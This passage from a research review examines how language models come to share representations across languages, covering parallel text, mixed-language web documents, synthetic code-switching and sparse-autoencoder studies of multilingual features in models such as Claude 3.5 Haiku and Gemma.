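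This control was sensible because without it, the 5% model would have differed from the 0% model in its sentences as well as their arrangement. But it means the experiment tests the effect of placing sentences next to their translations, not the effect of including translated content at all. Scattered translations could help by making the statistics of the two languages more alike, as they may have done in Dufter and Schütze's small Bible corpus.

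Other links between the languages also remained. All four models used one list of about 50,000 tokens for both languages, so they still had anchors. Kallini and colleagues' autoregressive models depended heavily on such anchors. The web text may also have contained stray translations. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) reports small amounts of them in a nine-language corpus that came from closely related sources and had no deliberately added parallel text. Shao and colleagues found that such text matters for translation. Leino and Tiedemann mention stray translations and limited model capacity as possible reasons for the similar results.

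The experiment therefore suggests only that, when two languages share tokens and the corpus already contains translated sentences, putting up to 5% of the text into translation pairs adds little to alignment by the end of training. It doesn't show that the structure of the world aligned the languages in the 0% model, because shared tokens and scattered translations could have aligned them.

### Learning to translate

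Other researchers report large benefits from parallel text. For *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on up to 167 billion tokens, mostly English. In one version, they spread English-Chinese and English-Indonesian translation pairs through the text. In another, they used the same sentences but shuffled the English ones, so that each Chinese or Indonesian sentence came before a random English one. The table shows translation quality when each prompt included five examples. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

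| Training text | English to Indonesian | Indonesian to English | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added translations | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Translations apart | 3.3 | 13.9 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Translations together | 31.8 | 33.7 | 23.2 | 12.5 |

Pairing clearly made a large difference to translation. Random English sentences might have taught the second model that neighbouring sentences in different languages are unrelated, but this can't be the main reason for the gap, because a model trained on only the foreign halves, without those neighbours, also translated poorly.

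That doesn't contradict Leino and Tiedemann, because they didn't test translation and Qorib and colleagues didn't measure how similarly their models represented the languages. A model could represent "rain" and its Indonesian equivalent similarly without having learned that a certain kind of prompt calls for a translation.

Another of Qorib and colleagues' experiments shows that translation scores are a poor guide to what two languages share in a model. When they ended training with pairs that always went from English to Indonesian, the model scored 44.2 in that direction when given no examples. In the opposite direction it scored 0.07, lower than the 1.5 of a model with no added translations. If the pairs had helped mainly by bringing the two languages' representations together, translation should have improved somewhat in both directions. However, the representations may have come together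 while the model also learned always to answer in Indonesian.

Gains on other tasks were smaller. On eight English tests of common sense, Qorib and colleagues' model averaged 51.3% when translations were kept together and 50.6% when they were separated, and they trained each version only once. In a follow-up, *OpenSeal*, Nguyen, Qorib and Ng (2026) continued training an existing 7-billion-parameter English model on sentence pairs in English and Southeast Asian languages. When they replaced the Southeast Asian halves with unrelated text in those languages, translation into English fell from 38.0 to 23.2 BLEU. Accuracy at recognising paraphrases fell from 64.7% to 62.5%, while scores on XNLI and on a test of cause and effect didn't change significantly.

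Reid and Artetxe (2022), in *On the Role of Parallel Data in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, had already asked whether such gains come from the translated text or from training on the pairing. The closest test of pairing alone is in *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, which trained models on English documents and their machine translations into French or Swahili. One version joined each document to its translation, and the other sampled the same documents independently. Average scores on understanding tasks never differed by more than 1.64 points for English and French or 1.44 for English and Swahili, and neither version consistently scored higher. This agrees with Leino and Tiedemann's result, but at a much higher proportion of parallel text, since every document had a translation in the corpus.

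Translation scores were far less stable. The English-French model trained on joined documents scored 0.24 BLEU after 80 billion tokens and 14.2 after 120 billion. Its shared features are unlikely to have almost vanished and then returned, so the score probably depends heavily on whether the model responds to the prompt by translating.

To avoid this problem, the researchers measured how much the models' loss on a passage fell when its translation was added to the context, and subtracted the effect of adding unrelated text of the same length. For English and French, the translations reduced the loss by 1.00 to 1.32 nats per token in the models trained on joined documents, some of which had also trained on separate ones. The reduction was 0.72 to 0.87 in the model trained only on separate documents. A reduction of x nats multiplies the probability of a typical correct token by eˣ, so even this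 model more than doubled it. For Swahili passages, its reduction was only 0.37 nats, compared with 0.62 to 0.69 for the others. Copied names and numbers may account for some of these gains. Still, the model trained only on separate documents could use a translation, and training on pairs made models better at it.

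## A web corpus with its mixed-language documents removed

Leino and Tiedemann added translation pairs to their training text. Ordinary web text already contains some, along with many other documents that mix languages, but for years few researchers counted them. Counting them became urgent when several groups reported that models trained only on English did surprisingly well in other languages.

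Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, used a language classifier to look line by line for other languages in six English corpora used to train models such as BERT, RoBERTa and T5. All six contained some, from about 300,000 foreign tokens in a collection of books to an estimated 406 million in C4, a web corpus whose makers had already used a classifier to remove foreign text. Other languages made up only 0.78% of RoBERTa's training text and 0.22% of T5's.

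Blevins and Zettlemoyer also read 200 of the flagged lines from each corpus. Most were entirely in another language, but 22 of those from C4 mixed English with another language and 4 contained a translation. RoBERTa tagged parts of speech better in languages with more text in its training data (a rank correlation of 0.67 for the larger version). Grammatical distance from English was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of −0.30.

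These scores show that a model can learn some Polish from a little Polish text, but they are weaker evidence about whether it shares features across languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer trained each tagger on labelled examples in the language they tested, so a model could do well without using anything it had learned from English. They also didn't retrain a model on cleaned text, which they thought nearly impossible at that scale.

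The counts ease the earlier worry about contamination in the separate single-language models. Just under a million of the English Wikipedia's 2 billion tokens, or 0.05%, were foreign. Wu and colleagues, like Artetxe and colleagues, trained their English models on Wikipedia, so contamination is unlikely to explain their results.

### Thirty million accidental translations

In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) examined the training text of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters that could translate although its developers had not deliberately given it any translations. They split the text into pieces of up to 2,048 tokens, each a document or part of one, and labelled the language of every token. English appeared alongside one of 44 other languages in 1.4% of the pieces. At least one sentence appeared with its translation in 0.34% of them, and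 the full text contained more than 30 million such pairs.

They read 100 of the English-French pieces to see how the languages were mixed. Twenty contained translations, and another 20 had related content, such as a summary in the other language. In 24, unrelated French and English text appeared on the same page. Another 21 cited foreign names or book titles, and 5 were errors. Only 10 were code-switching in the everyday sense of people changing languages in conversation.

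Briakou and colleagues then trained smaller models with and without the training examples that contained translations, which made up 0.5% of the total. They replaced the removed examples with other mixed-language text. The table shows BLEU scores for translation from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no example translations in the prompt.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
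|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No mixed-language text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Without the translations, the smaller model lost more than half its score, and the larger one lost less than a tenth. With five examples in the prompt, the smaller model lost 5.9 points and the larger one lost 3.0. Larger models may therefore depend less on accidental translations, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Both models also trained on the same amount of text, which was probably too little for the larger one.

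The 17.3 in the last row is surprising for a model supposedly trained only on English. Briakou and colleagues found that this ability was limited to languages written in the Latin alphabet, and suggested that the larger model could use shared spelling and the foreign text their filter had missed. Shared tokens and imperfect filtering are also the main difficulties in interpreting Shao and colleagues' later experiment.

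### Finding the mixed documents

Shao and colleagues examined their models' internals as well as testing translation. For each of French, German and Spanish, they combined 60 billion tokens of web text in that language with 60 billion in English. They then trained four models per language: one on all the text, one without the mixed-language documents, one with the parallel documents restored, and one with the code-switched documents restored. Each of the 12 models had 24 layers and 1.35 billion parameters.

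To find the mixed documents, they first ran a classifier on each sentence and averaged its language scores over the document, giving longer sentences more weight. If p is the resulting share of French in an English-French document, the entropy is

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

Entropy is zero when a document is all in one language and highest when its languages have equal shares. With natural logarithms, an even split between two languages gives 0.69. Shao and colleagues kept every document above 0.1 as a candidate. These candidates made up about 5% of the corpus.

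A large language model, Llama 3.3, then picked out the 2% of the corpus that was actually bilingual. It sorted these documents into parallel (14%), code-switched (72%) and miscellaneous (14%), where the text in one language was unrelated to the text in the other. "Code-switched" here covers any document in which the text in the two languages is related in meaning but not translated. This includes forum threads in two languages and articles with foreign quotations or technical terms, and the largest single source was the image-sharing site Pinterest.

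### The loss of translation

Shao and colleagues gave the models five examples in each prompt and measured translation in BLEU.

| Direction | All documents | Mixed documents removed | Parallel restored | Code-switched restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 16.2 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 4.6 |
| German to English | 24.6 | 14.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| English to Spanish | 17.7 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
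| Spanish to English | 21.4 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 16.0 |
| English to French | 25.4 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| French to English | 28.6 | 15.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |
| Reported average | 22.3 | 9.8 | 20.2 | 12.4 |

The last three averages are slightly too low. The scores above them average 10.3, 21.2 and 13.8, but the difference doesn't change the overall result. Parallel documents made up only about 0.3% of the text, but restoring them recovered nearly all of the lost translation quality. This fits the large gains Qorib and colleagues got from controlled translation pairs.

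Restoring the code-switched documents had no clear effect on German translation, but it recovered between a quarter and three fifths of the loss in Spanish and French. Shao and colleagues conclude that these documents contribute very little to translation, which fits the German result but not the other two. The amount of code-switched text can't explain the difference, because German had the most. Llama may have left more short translations among the Spanish and French documents, or some of the difference may be chance, since each model was trained only once.

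Part of the collapse has little to do with how the models represent meaning. When Shao and colleagues examined 1,000 translations from English into German, the model trained without mixed-language documents wrote German only 43.6% of the time, compared with 86.6% for the model trained on everything. Most of the other answers were in English. PaLM had a similar problem. Without examples in the prompt, it answered in the right language 69% of the time when the prompt named the languages in English, and 97% of the time when the prompt used each language's own name, such as "Français". A model can therefore appear unable to translate because it has not identified the target language.

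But the German that the model did write was also worse, scoring 7.7 BLEU compared with 17.4. Its translations usually kept the gist but lost details. One rendered "his kids" as the German for "his family", and another left out "immediately". These errors suggest that the model had matched the languages approximately, but had not always matched specific words.

### Matching sentences and matching words

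Shao and colleagues tested this on 3,000 translated sentence pairs and 2,000 word pairs from a bilingual dictionary. For each sentence or word, they checked whether the nearest representation in the other language was that of the correct translation. Removing mixed-language documents changed the results much more for words than for sentences.

| Layer | Sentences, all documents | Sentences, mixed removed | Words, all documents | Words, mixed removed |
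|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 1.8% | 5.8% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 60.6% | 55.9% | 40.7% | 19.7% |
| 12 | 93.7% | 92.5% | 68.7% | 55.1% |
| 23 | 81.2% | 79.4% | 25.5% | 18.4% |

Unlike Leino and Tiedemann's correlation score, this test compares representations without first rotating them to match. The 92.5% is therefore good evidence that English and its partner languages share coordinates for sentences even after most of the mixed-language documents are removed.

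It is weaker evidence that the model has one feature for "child" and its German equivalent. A sentence offers many clues to its translation, such as its subject, its length and any names or numbers in it. Averaging over the words also strengthens whatever they have in common. Suppose the representation of each word is the sum of three parts at right angles to each other: one for the subject of the whole sentence, one for the meaning of the word and one that is specific to the language. Let their squared lengths be T, M and L. If the parts for different words are unrelated except for the common subject, a sentence of n words and its translation have a cosine similarity of

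(T + M/n) / (T + M/n + L/n).

If T = 0.2, M = 0.3 and L = 0.5, the similarity is 0.50 for one word and 0.90 for a sentence of 20 words. If the model instead represents word meanings separately in each language, M no longer contributes to the match. The similarity then falls to 0.20 for the single word, but only to 0.83 for the sentence. A test on sentences could therefore easily miss a large loss of shared features for individual concepts.

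The scores for words are therefore more relevant to such features. The model trained without mixed documents scored about 80% as high as the other model at layer 12, and less than half as high at layer 6. It did slightly better at layer 0, so the loss does not come from the embeddings. This model seems to match words later in the network and less completely. Random guessing would find the right word only about once in 2,000 attempts, so 55.1% still represents a lot of sharing.

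However, this test may exaggerate the loss. Online dictionaries were among the main sources of parallel text, and a word by itself looks more like a dictionary entry than like ordinary prose, so the model trained on the full corpus had been trained on exactly this kind of input. Neither word pairs nor averaged sentences show whether "child" and its German equivalent share a feature when they occur in the middle of a story.

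### Foreign text below the threshold

The filter also left some mixed text behind. An English article that is 2% French has an entropy of

−0.02 ln 0.02 − 0.98 ln 0.98 ≈ 0.078 + 0.020 = 0.098,

which is just under the threshold. An article of 1,500 words could therefore include a French quotation of about 30 words and stay in the corpus. Shao and colleagues don't state which logarithm they used. With base 2, the limit would be about 1.3%, or 20 words.

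Loanwords are even harder to catch, because the classifier scores whole sentences, and a phrase such as "déjà vu" hardly makes an English sentence look French. The classifier would usually miss a translation in brackets after a technical term for the same reason.

If the remaining documents contained an average of 0.1% foreign text, that would still be about 120 million tokens for each pair of languages. The parallel documents that restored translation came to roughly 350 million tokens, assuming they were of average length. Doshi and colleagues found that their artificial languages needed less mixing to reach common coordinates when there was more text, so this remaining foreign text could matter here, although nobody has measured how much.

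The problem is worse for code-switched text than for parallel text. A page that gives everything in two languages has an entropy near 0.69, about seven times the threshold, so the filter should rarely miss it. The experiment is therefore a good test of removing fully translated pages, but a much weaker test of removing all contact between the languages.

### Tests that could hardly change

Shao and colleagues report that understanding and reasoning stayed stable when mixed-language documents were removed, and suggest that models can share these abilities across languages without any bilingual text. The scores are less informative than these claims imply.

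| Test | Guessing | All documents | Mixed documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, German | 33% | 44.5% | 43.4% |
| ARC (school science questions), German | 25% | 22.9% | 24.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending), German | 25% | 34.8% | 35.0% |
| PAWS-X (recognising paraphrases), Spanish | 50% | 50.1% | 53.1% |
| PAWS-X, French | 50% | 52.6% | 47.9% |
| XWinograd (working out what a pronoun refers to), French | 50% | 61.5% | 66.3% |

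We can learn almost nothing from the German science questions and the paraphrases, because a model that is guessing on them will keep guessing however its training text changes. Two of the French scores moved by nearly five points in opposite directions, which is probably noise.

The tests with scores clearly above chance have another problem. Each is in a single language, and every model trained on about 60 billion tokens of that language, so a model could learn to choose sensible German endings from German text alone. Shao and colleagues point out that English HellaSwag scores varied with whether the other language was French, German or Spanish. This indicates that the second language affects the first, but the effect could come from shared features or from competition for space in the model.

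Rooryck and colleagues found that training on code-switched text made models far better at matching English and Chinese sentences, but raised the average score on a similar set of benchmarks only from 46.36 to 46.72. Alignment can therefore change a lot with little effect on benchmarks, so stable scores are poor evidence that it has stayed the same.

Shao and colleagues also ran two question-answering tests that did cross languages. In the first, the question and answer were in a different language from the passage, and accuracy fell from 30.4% to 27.5% without mixed documents. In the second, only the question was in a different language, and accuracy rose slightly, from 21.7% to 23.2%. The difference makes sense if removing mixed documents mainly hurts translation, because only the first test requires the model to answer in a different language from the passage. The second test is therefore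 better evidence that understanding across languages survived.

All four languages in the study use the Latin alphabet, and each model used a single 32,000-token vocabulary for both its languages. Removing mixed documents left in place the names, numbers and similar-looking words that English shares with French. Kallini and colleagues found that autoregressive models depend heavily on such shared tokens, so these may have kept the languages aligned after the mixed documents were removed. A pair like English and Chinese shares far fewer of them.

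### Chinese text with the English taken out

In *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested that pair and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens of English and 600 million of Chinese. About half the Chinese documents contained some English, but only 0.4% of the English documents contained Chinese.

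They removed the mixed documents by replacing each with an unmixed one from the same source. For comparison, they trained another model on a corpus in which they replaced the same number of unmixed documents and kept the mixed ones. They measured alignment with MEXA, a score from 0 to 1 for how reliably a sentence is closer to its own translation than to other sentences.

| Training text | Chinese perplexity (lower is better) | MEXA | Accuracy on two Chinese tests |
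|---|---|---|---|
| Unmixed documents replaced | 40.5 | 0.66 | 37.9% |
| Mixed documents replaced | 66.0 | 0.43 | 32.8% |

Some of this loss may come from a change in subject matter. The English in Chinese documents is often a proper noun or a technical term, such as "Microsoft" or "CAR-T", a cancer treatment. Chinese documents with no English are presumably less likely to discuss software or new medicines. The comparison model doesn't control for this, because it kept its mixed documents. Wang and colleagues measured perplexity on Chinese Wikipedia, where foreign names are common, so a model trained on Chinese text without those names would do badly even if its Chinese were otherwise as good. The change in subject matter also made the Chinese text less comparable with the English, which could have lowered alignment.

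The replacement also removed anchors, because words like "Microsoft" make up much of the overlap between the two vocabularies. Kallini and colleagues had the same difficulty with their Chinese and Arabic models. In French, removing the mixed documents still leaves thousands of shared tokens. Both studies could therefore be right about the languages they tested.

Another important difference is that Shao and colleagues' models had 100 times as much text in their second language as Wang and colleagues' models had in Chinese. A model trained on little Chinese has more to gain from English, and Schäfer and colleagues found that copies of English shared more when one copy dominated. Nobody has yet varied the alphabet and the balance between languages separately in an experiment that removes mixed documents.

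Wang and colleagues also restored one kind of mixture at a time. They define code-switching more broadly than usual, to include words and sentences followed by a translation, usually in brackets. Shao and colleagues would have counted many of these as parallel text.

| Kind of mixture restored | Chinese perplexity, restored to Chinese documents | Chinese perplexity, restored to English documents |
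|---|---|---|
| Sentence followed by its translation | 64.0 | 65.0 |
| Sentence in the other language, no translation | 59.5 | 59.8 |
| Word followed by its translation | 60.4 | 60.3 |
| Word in the other language, no translation | 62.0 | 57.5 |

Translated sentences helped least, even though parallel documents restored translation in Shao and colleagues' models. These results are compatible because predicting Chinese and translating into it are different tasks. The comparison also doesn't adjust for how common each kind was. No kind alone brought perplexity close to 40.

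### Natural and synthetic switching

Natural code-switching is rare in most text, so Wang and colleagues generated more. They used a translation model to replace or annotate whole sentences. To switch single words, they had GPT-4o-mini produce switched sentences from translated pairs, then trained a smaller model on the results to do the same. Inserting 100 million tokens of Chinese into English documents raised average accuracy on Chinese tests from 41.4% to 43.1%. Adding 2 billion tokens of ordinary Chinese text instead raised it to 43.0%, so the switched text produced a similar gain on these tests with a twentieth of the tokens.

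With 2 billion switched tokens, the best mixture reached 45.7%. After fine-tuning on English XNLI, that model scored 70.8% in Chinese, compared with 67.3% for the model trained with additional ordinary Chinese text. Their English scores were almost equal, so the gap in Chinese is direct evidence of better transfer. The switched text was worse for learning Chinese itself, though, with a perplexity of 34.1 compared with 29.0. When Wang and colleagues instead inserted English into the small Chinese corpus, the gains shrank once they altered more than about 60% of the sentences.

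Synthetic switching is so effective partly because it puts a word exactly where its translation belongs. In one of Rooryck and colleagues' documents, a Chinese speaker says that they can't swim, and the English word "swim" replaces the Chinese verb. Suppose a program replaces a word x with its translation y at a fixed rate q, whatever the context. If x originally occurred N(x, c) times in context c, then y now occurs there about q · N(x, c) times. The rate cancels when one calculates how often each context accompanies the inserted word, so

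P(c | y) = P(c | x).

The inserted word appears in the same contexts as the word it replaces, so training strongly favors similar representations of the two. The anchors that Wu and colleagues made from a dictionary worked the same way.

People switch languages at varying rates. *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn, 2026) describes a theory in which one language supplies the grammar of a sentence and the other mostly supplies nouns, verbs and adjectives. Another theory holds that speakers switch only where the word orders of the two languages agree. People also switch for particular reasons, such as to name a product or quote someone. The name "Microsoft" in a Chinese article doesn't replace a common Chinese word, so the sentence gives the model little help in matching ordinary vocabulary. Much of what Shao and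 colleagues classified as code-switching is of this kind, and Rooryck and colleagues note that it doesn't match their own use of the term.

Synthetic switching also adds translation information from outside the corpus. Wang and colleagues used a translation model and translated sentences, and Rooryck and colleagues used a large language model that could already handle all three languages. In effect, they condensed parallel text into single sentences. Their gains show that a model can use such information when it is plentiful, but we can infer little from them about whether a few natural switches would align languages.

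### Different methods, different results

The effect of synthetic switching depends heavily on how researchers create the switched text. Huang and colleagues built dictionaries from translated film subtitles and used them to replace about 10% of the words in a 100-million-token corpus. In their English-Dutch models, this strongly increased the average cosine similarity between translations, a measure that Leino and Tiedemann had treated as unreliable. In their English-Chinese models, switching without fine-tuning lowered scores on Chinese tests of knowledge and grammar by about 4 points.

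Rooryck and colleagues found nearly the reverse pattern. At the best layer, switching raised sentence matching from 84% to 91% for English and Dutch, but from 7% to 68% for English and Chinese. One likely reason is that they switched words using a language model, which chose words to suit the sentence. A dictionary can pick the wrong sense and break the grammar, which would do more damage between languages as different as English and Chinese. Their Dutch models also had little room to improve.

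Even without switching, Rooryck and colleagues' models connected English and Chinese to some extent. They typically ranked the correct translation of a sentence about 105th among 997 candidates, compared with about 499th by chance. Switching also improved the matching of words that the researchers had never inserted into foreign sentences, about 70% as much as it did for inserted words. It seems to have sharpened a rough alignment across the whole vocabulary, so the 5.5% of translations that the ordinary models picked correctly understates how well they already connected the two languages.

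Better word alignment between two languages does not necessarily transfer facts from one to the other. Gaber and colleagues randomly replaced words in English and Arabic text with dictionary translations. Reading a fact in one language was still only 2.2% as useful for recalling it in the second language as reading it in the second language directly, compared with 0.9% without the replacements.

Zeng, Feng and Frank (2026), in *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM*, came closest to testing the effect of arranging two languages differently while keeping their content the same. They asked whether it matters if a bilingual child hears one language from each parent or a mixture from both. Since researchers can't assign children to households, they had GPT-4 write 100 million words of parent-child conversation and translate it into Spanish. They then trained small GPT-style models on different arrangements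 of the two versions.

In one arrangement, each conversation was in either English or Spanish, chosen at random. In another, each speaker always used the same language. In the third, the language changed between sentences, and in the fourth, it changed within them. Zeng and colleagues found no strong differences overall. All four kinds of model scored between 74.5% and 75.7% on a test of English grammar, and they were almost equally good at rating how similar English words are.

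Their one measure across languages was more sensitive. They compared the similarity of English and Spanish words inside the models with human judgments. All the bilingual models did better than models trained on one language, and switching between sentences gave the best results. When they plotted the embeddings, English and Spanish words overlapped most in the model trained on switches within sentences. Switching therefore seems to have brought the vocabularies closer together, but separate English and Spanish conversations were enough to produce much of the effect.

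The perplexities are harder to use because Zeng and colleagues made a new token list for each arrangement, and perplexity per token depends on how the list divides up words. Text that switched languages between sentences gave an English perplexity of 5.26, compared with 2.61 for separate conversations. The conversations were also unusually well matched, since GPT-4 wrote them all from similar instructions and the Spanish versions were translations. This matching and the many words that English and Spanish spell alike may have left little for switching to add.

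## Shared features inside large language models

Transfer and retrieval scores describe a whole model, but researchers can now also look in large models for individual shared features, such as a direction that responds to rain in both English and Chinese text. Finding such a feature doesn't explain where it came from. In Kallini and colleagues' small models, some tokens with different meanings ended up with similar representations just because they shared a token ID. If a shared feature in a large model had a similar origin, it should respond most strongly to words that look the same in both languages.

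Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes a model's internal numbers using a large dictionary of directions, with only a few active at once. If x is a token's representation at some layer, the autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M.

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ is its activity, which is zero for nearly all features on any one token. One feature might be active mostly on text about earthquakes, and another mostly on French text. A transcoder uses the same kind of dictionary to predict the output of a step in the model's computation from that step's input, so researchers can trace how features at one layer affect features at later layers. Both methods are approximate because the dictionary always misses part of the original.

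### Opposites in three languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers found features for opposites, smallness and largeness that were active in all three languages, and others that tracked which language to answer in.

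When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot". The first swap changed the answer only when the synonym features were about four times as active as in the English prompt. The experiment therefore shows that these features can control the answer in all three languages, but it is less clear how much they contribute at their normal strength.

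Of the 27 features the researchers had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, and 10 had enough influence to appear in all three simplified diagrams of the computation. The researchers chose these features for being multilingual, so the figures don't estimate how much the model shares in general. In other examples, the same features contributed most to the output even though the prompts had no tokens in common, so those features can't simply be recognising a word present in every prompt. But the researchers didn't vary Claude's training text, so shared tokens and translations in that text could still have produced the features.

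For a broader estimate, they had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese, then divided the number of features active in both versions of a paragraph by the number active in either. In the middle layers, translations overlapped much more than unrelated paragraphs did. The first and last layers were more specific to each language.

The comparison with unrelated paragraphs is essential because some overlap occurs by chance. If each feature has a probability q of being active somewhere in a passage, two unrelated passages will have an overlap of about

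q² / (2q − q²) = q / (2 − q).

This is 5% when q is 0.1 and 33% when q is 0.5, so longer passages overlap more whatever they are about. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, noticed that overlap rose with length and checked whether chance was the reason. They compared single sentences from English paragraphs and their French translations. The last sentences overlapped more than the first, although they were not longer on average. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less. Jermyn and Gurnee conclude that the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes the text.

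Neither comparison controls for names and numbers. A paragraph and its French translation usually contain the same ones, while unrelated paragraphs don't, so a feature for a particular surname would count as evidence of shared meaning. This matters less for Chinese, because most foreign names appear in Chinese characters.

Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, and the increase was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese. Because Chinese uses a different script, words spelled alike are unlikely to explain the increase. The world-structure explanation predicts it if larger models predict text better. But the increase could also come from differences in the two models' training text, or from the larger model learning more from the same translations. In Dufter and Schütze's experiments, a larger model aligned languages less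 well, but that model was far too large for its small corpus.

### Grammar, slang and translation

*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, by Brinkmann and colleagues, examined two models with about 8 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. The models often used the same features for a grammatical concept in many languages. When the researchers removed only the multilingual features, the accuracy of classifiers for these concepts fell to near chance across languages. The researchers could also change the models' translations in specific ways using these features.

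This is strong evidence that the features are shared and that the models use them. It is weaker evidence about their origin, because Brinkmann and colleagues studied finished models, each with one token list for all its languages, and nobody had removed translations from the training text. Shared tokens could also explain some grammatical features. English, French and Spanish often mark the plural with a final "s", so a plural feature shared by all three could have started from that letter. Turkish uses "-lar" or "-ler", so a feature that also worked in Turkish would be harder to explain this way.

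*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that shared tokens can't be the whole explanation. Mechanisms for handling syntax carried over between languages with different scripts better than a control did. But token overlap was closely correlated with how similar the languages were in other ways, and the study was too small to separate their effects.

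Other researchers have counted features that recur across languages. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) looked for features involved in translation in four settings that differed in the source language, the target language or the language of the instructions. In Gemma 2, a Google model, each setting had between 42 and 83 consistent features, and 22 appeared in all four. In Gemma 3, each setting had between 45 and 206, and again 22 appeared in all four. However, Chinese was always either the source or the target, so a feature tied to Chinese could also have appeared in all four. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) reports that 9 of the 100 features most associated with slang at one layer, and 10 at a deeper one, were common to three languages. These counts show that features recur but don't explain why, because a feature learned from translations or shared tokens would recur too.

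### One language in two alphabets

Serbian is written in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a program can convert one to the other without loss. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used this to change the script of a text without changing its language or meaning. The study used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, along with paraphrases that native speakers had checked. Karne recorded which of 16,384 features were active at the end of each sentence in Gemma-3-27B, and averaged the overlap across all 62 layers.

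| Texts compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic | 0.73 |
| English and an English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

The two forms of Serbian share few word tokens, yet their features overlapped more than those of two English sentences with the same meaning. So most of the features active at the end of a sentence don't depend on its spelling. The earlier *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) also found that the overlap was unrelated to how much the two forms differed in number of tokens (a correlation of 0.055). This rules out an effect of sentence length, but not of particular tokens, such as the digits that both forms use.

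Karne controlled for wording as well as spelling, but all the sentences were translations or paraphrases of translations. Many Serbian websites also offer each page in both alphabets, so the training data may contain a lot of exact parallel text.

The second part of the study gives clearer signs that the training data has an effect. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and had labels describing a topic, such as "Olympic athletes". The table shows how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

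| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The features have an advantage in English and Russian because Karne chose ones that already responded in those languages. But the two Serbian columns are directly comparable, and a feature that responded only to meaning would do equally well in both. At layer 53, the features missed the Cyrillic version 35% more often than the Latin one.

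If shared tokens were the explanation, the result should be the opposite. Russian and Serbian have many related words that look the same in Cyrillic, so features chosen partly for responding to Russian should respond more to Serbian in Cyrillic than in Latin script. Karne suggests the amount of training text explains the result. Serbian makes up less than 0.3% of web pages, and its speakers are thought to use Latin more than Cyrillic online. Croatian, which is very close to Serbian, adds more Latin-script text.

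### Features bound to one language

Models also have features for individual languages. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, gave three models the same sentences in ten languages. They scored each feature by its average activity in one language minus its average activity in the other nine. One feature in Gemma 2 2B averaged 16.51 in Chinese, 4.69 in Japanese, 2.49 in Korean, 1.98 in Thai and almost nothing elsewhere. Its score for Chinese was therefore

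16.51 − (4.69 + 2.49 + 1.98 + 0.52 + 0.18)/9 ≈ 15.4.

Removing the top two features for a language made the model much worse at predicting text in that language but had little effect on most other languages, though in six layers one of the top two French features was also among the top two for Spanish. These features respond to the surrounding words as well as to the token itself. When a Korean noun followed Spanish words, the Spanish feature became more active on it and the Korean feature less active.

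Neither language-specific features nor the language-specific neurons that Leino and Tiedemann counted contradict the evidence for shared features, because a model also has to keep track of which language to write in.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, found that language-specific features and neurons depend heavily on script. Hindi written in Latin letters activated an almost entirely different set from ordinary Hindi, and that set barely overlapped with the English one either. Shuffling the words changed the active set much less. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai, the overlap between the sets for shuffled and ordinary text often exceeded 0.7.

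This seems to conflict with Karne's result for Serbian, but Verma and colleagues looked only at features selective for a language, whereas Karne included every active feature. Karne also notes that Hindi rewritten by a program is unusual text, while Serbian speakers use both alphabets. Together, the results suggest that changing the alphabet strongly affects how a model identifies a language but has less effect on how it represents meaning.

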